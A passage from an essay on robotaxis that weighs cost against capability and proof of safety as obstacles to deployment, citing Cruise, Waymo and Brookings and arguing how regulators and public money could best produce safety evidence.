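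Cost is a stronger rival explanation, at least outside the richest companies. It ended Cruise, and revenue figures from China suggest that a legal and competent robotaxi can still be a poor investment. Brookings quotes the journalist Timothy Lee's point that if the cars kept needing guidance, the wages of remote staff could cancel the savings from removing the driver. In that case, limited capability would be causing the expense, and better software would lower the cost.

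### Whether they are one problem

One could object that capability and proof are not separate obstacles, because a rare failure that nobody has seen is a problem for both. It raises the car's true crash rate, and because nobody has seen it, it also prevents testing from demonstrating a low upper bound on that rate. An engineer who wants to fix the failure and a regulator who wants to rule it out both need someone to find it first.

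This seems right for failures that are still undiscovered before launch. Searching for new situations on the road, on a track or in simulation serves both engineering and validation, whichever budget funds it.

Missing capability and missing proof become separate problems once someone finds a failure. When Waymo learned that its cars would drive into flood water, it had to repair the software, because more evidence would not have stopped them. After an effective repair, the software needs no further improvement on that point, but the regulator still needs to see the cars handle enough floods, school buses or closed lanes correctly. The two problems are also separate when a company moves to a new place. German officials could, with little effort, accept some of Waymo's American record as evidence about dry streets in Munich, but a record from Phoenix would not make the cars able to drive on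 ice.

The distinction between capability and proof also affects where money does the most good. Suppose an independent test programme costs $20 million and can settle whether a car meets the accepted rate. If a well-informed assessor is 80 per cent confident that the car does, the expected cost is $25 million per car cleared. If the assessor is only 10 per cent confident, the expected cost rises to $200 million, most of which would pay for tests that end in refusal. In that case, the money should go into the software first.

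Public money is better spent on evidence of safety than on driving software, because a company keeps the benefit of improving its own software and so has reason to pay for that itself. Each company will tend to spend too little on better benchmarks of human driving, counts of school buses and lane closures, and shared libraries of rare situations, because these would help its rivals just as much.

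Regulators also need different tools for each obstacle. When cars drive badly in certain conditions, it helps to keep them out of those conditions until they improve, as California did on its freeways. When the cars may be good enough but nobody can tell, it helps more to publish what evidence would suffice and to permit small fleets that can generate it. Dropping California's reporting requirements might put driverless Teslas in San Jose sooner, but regulators would know no more about how safely they drive.
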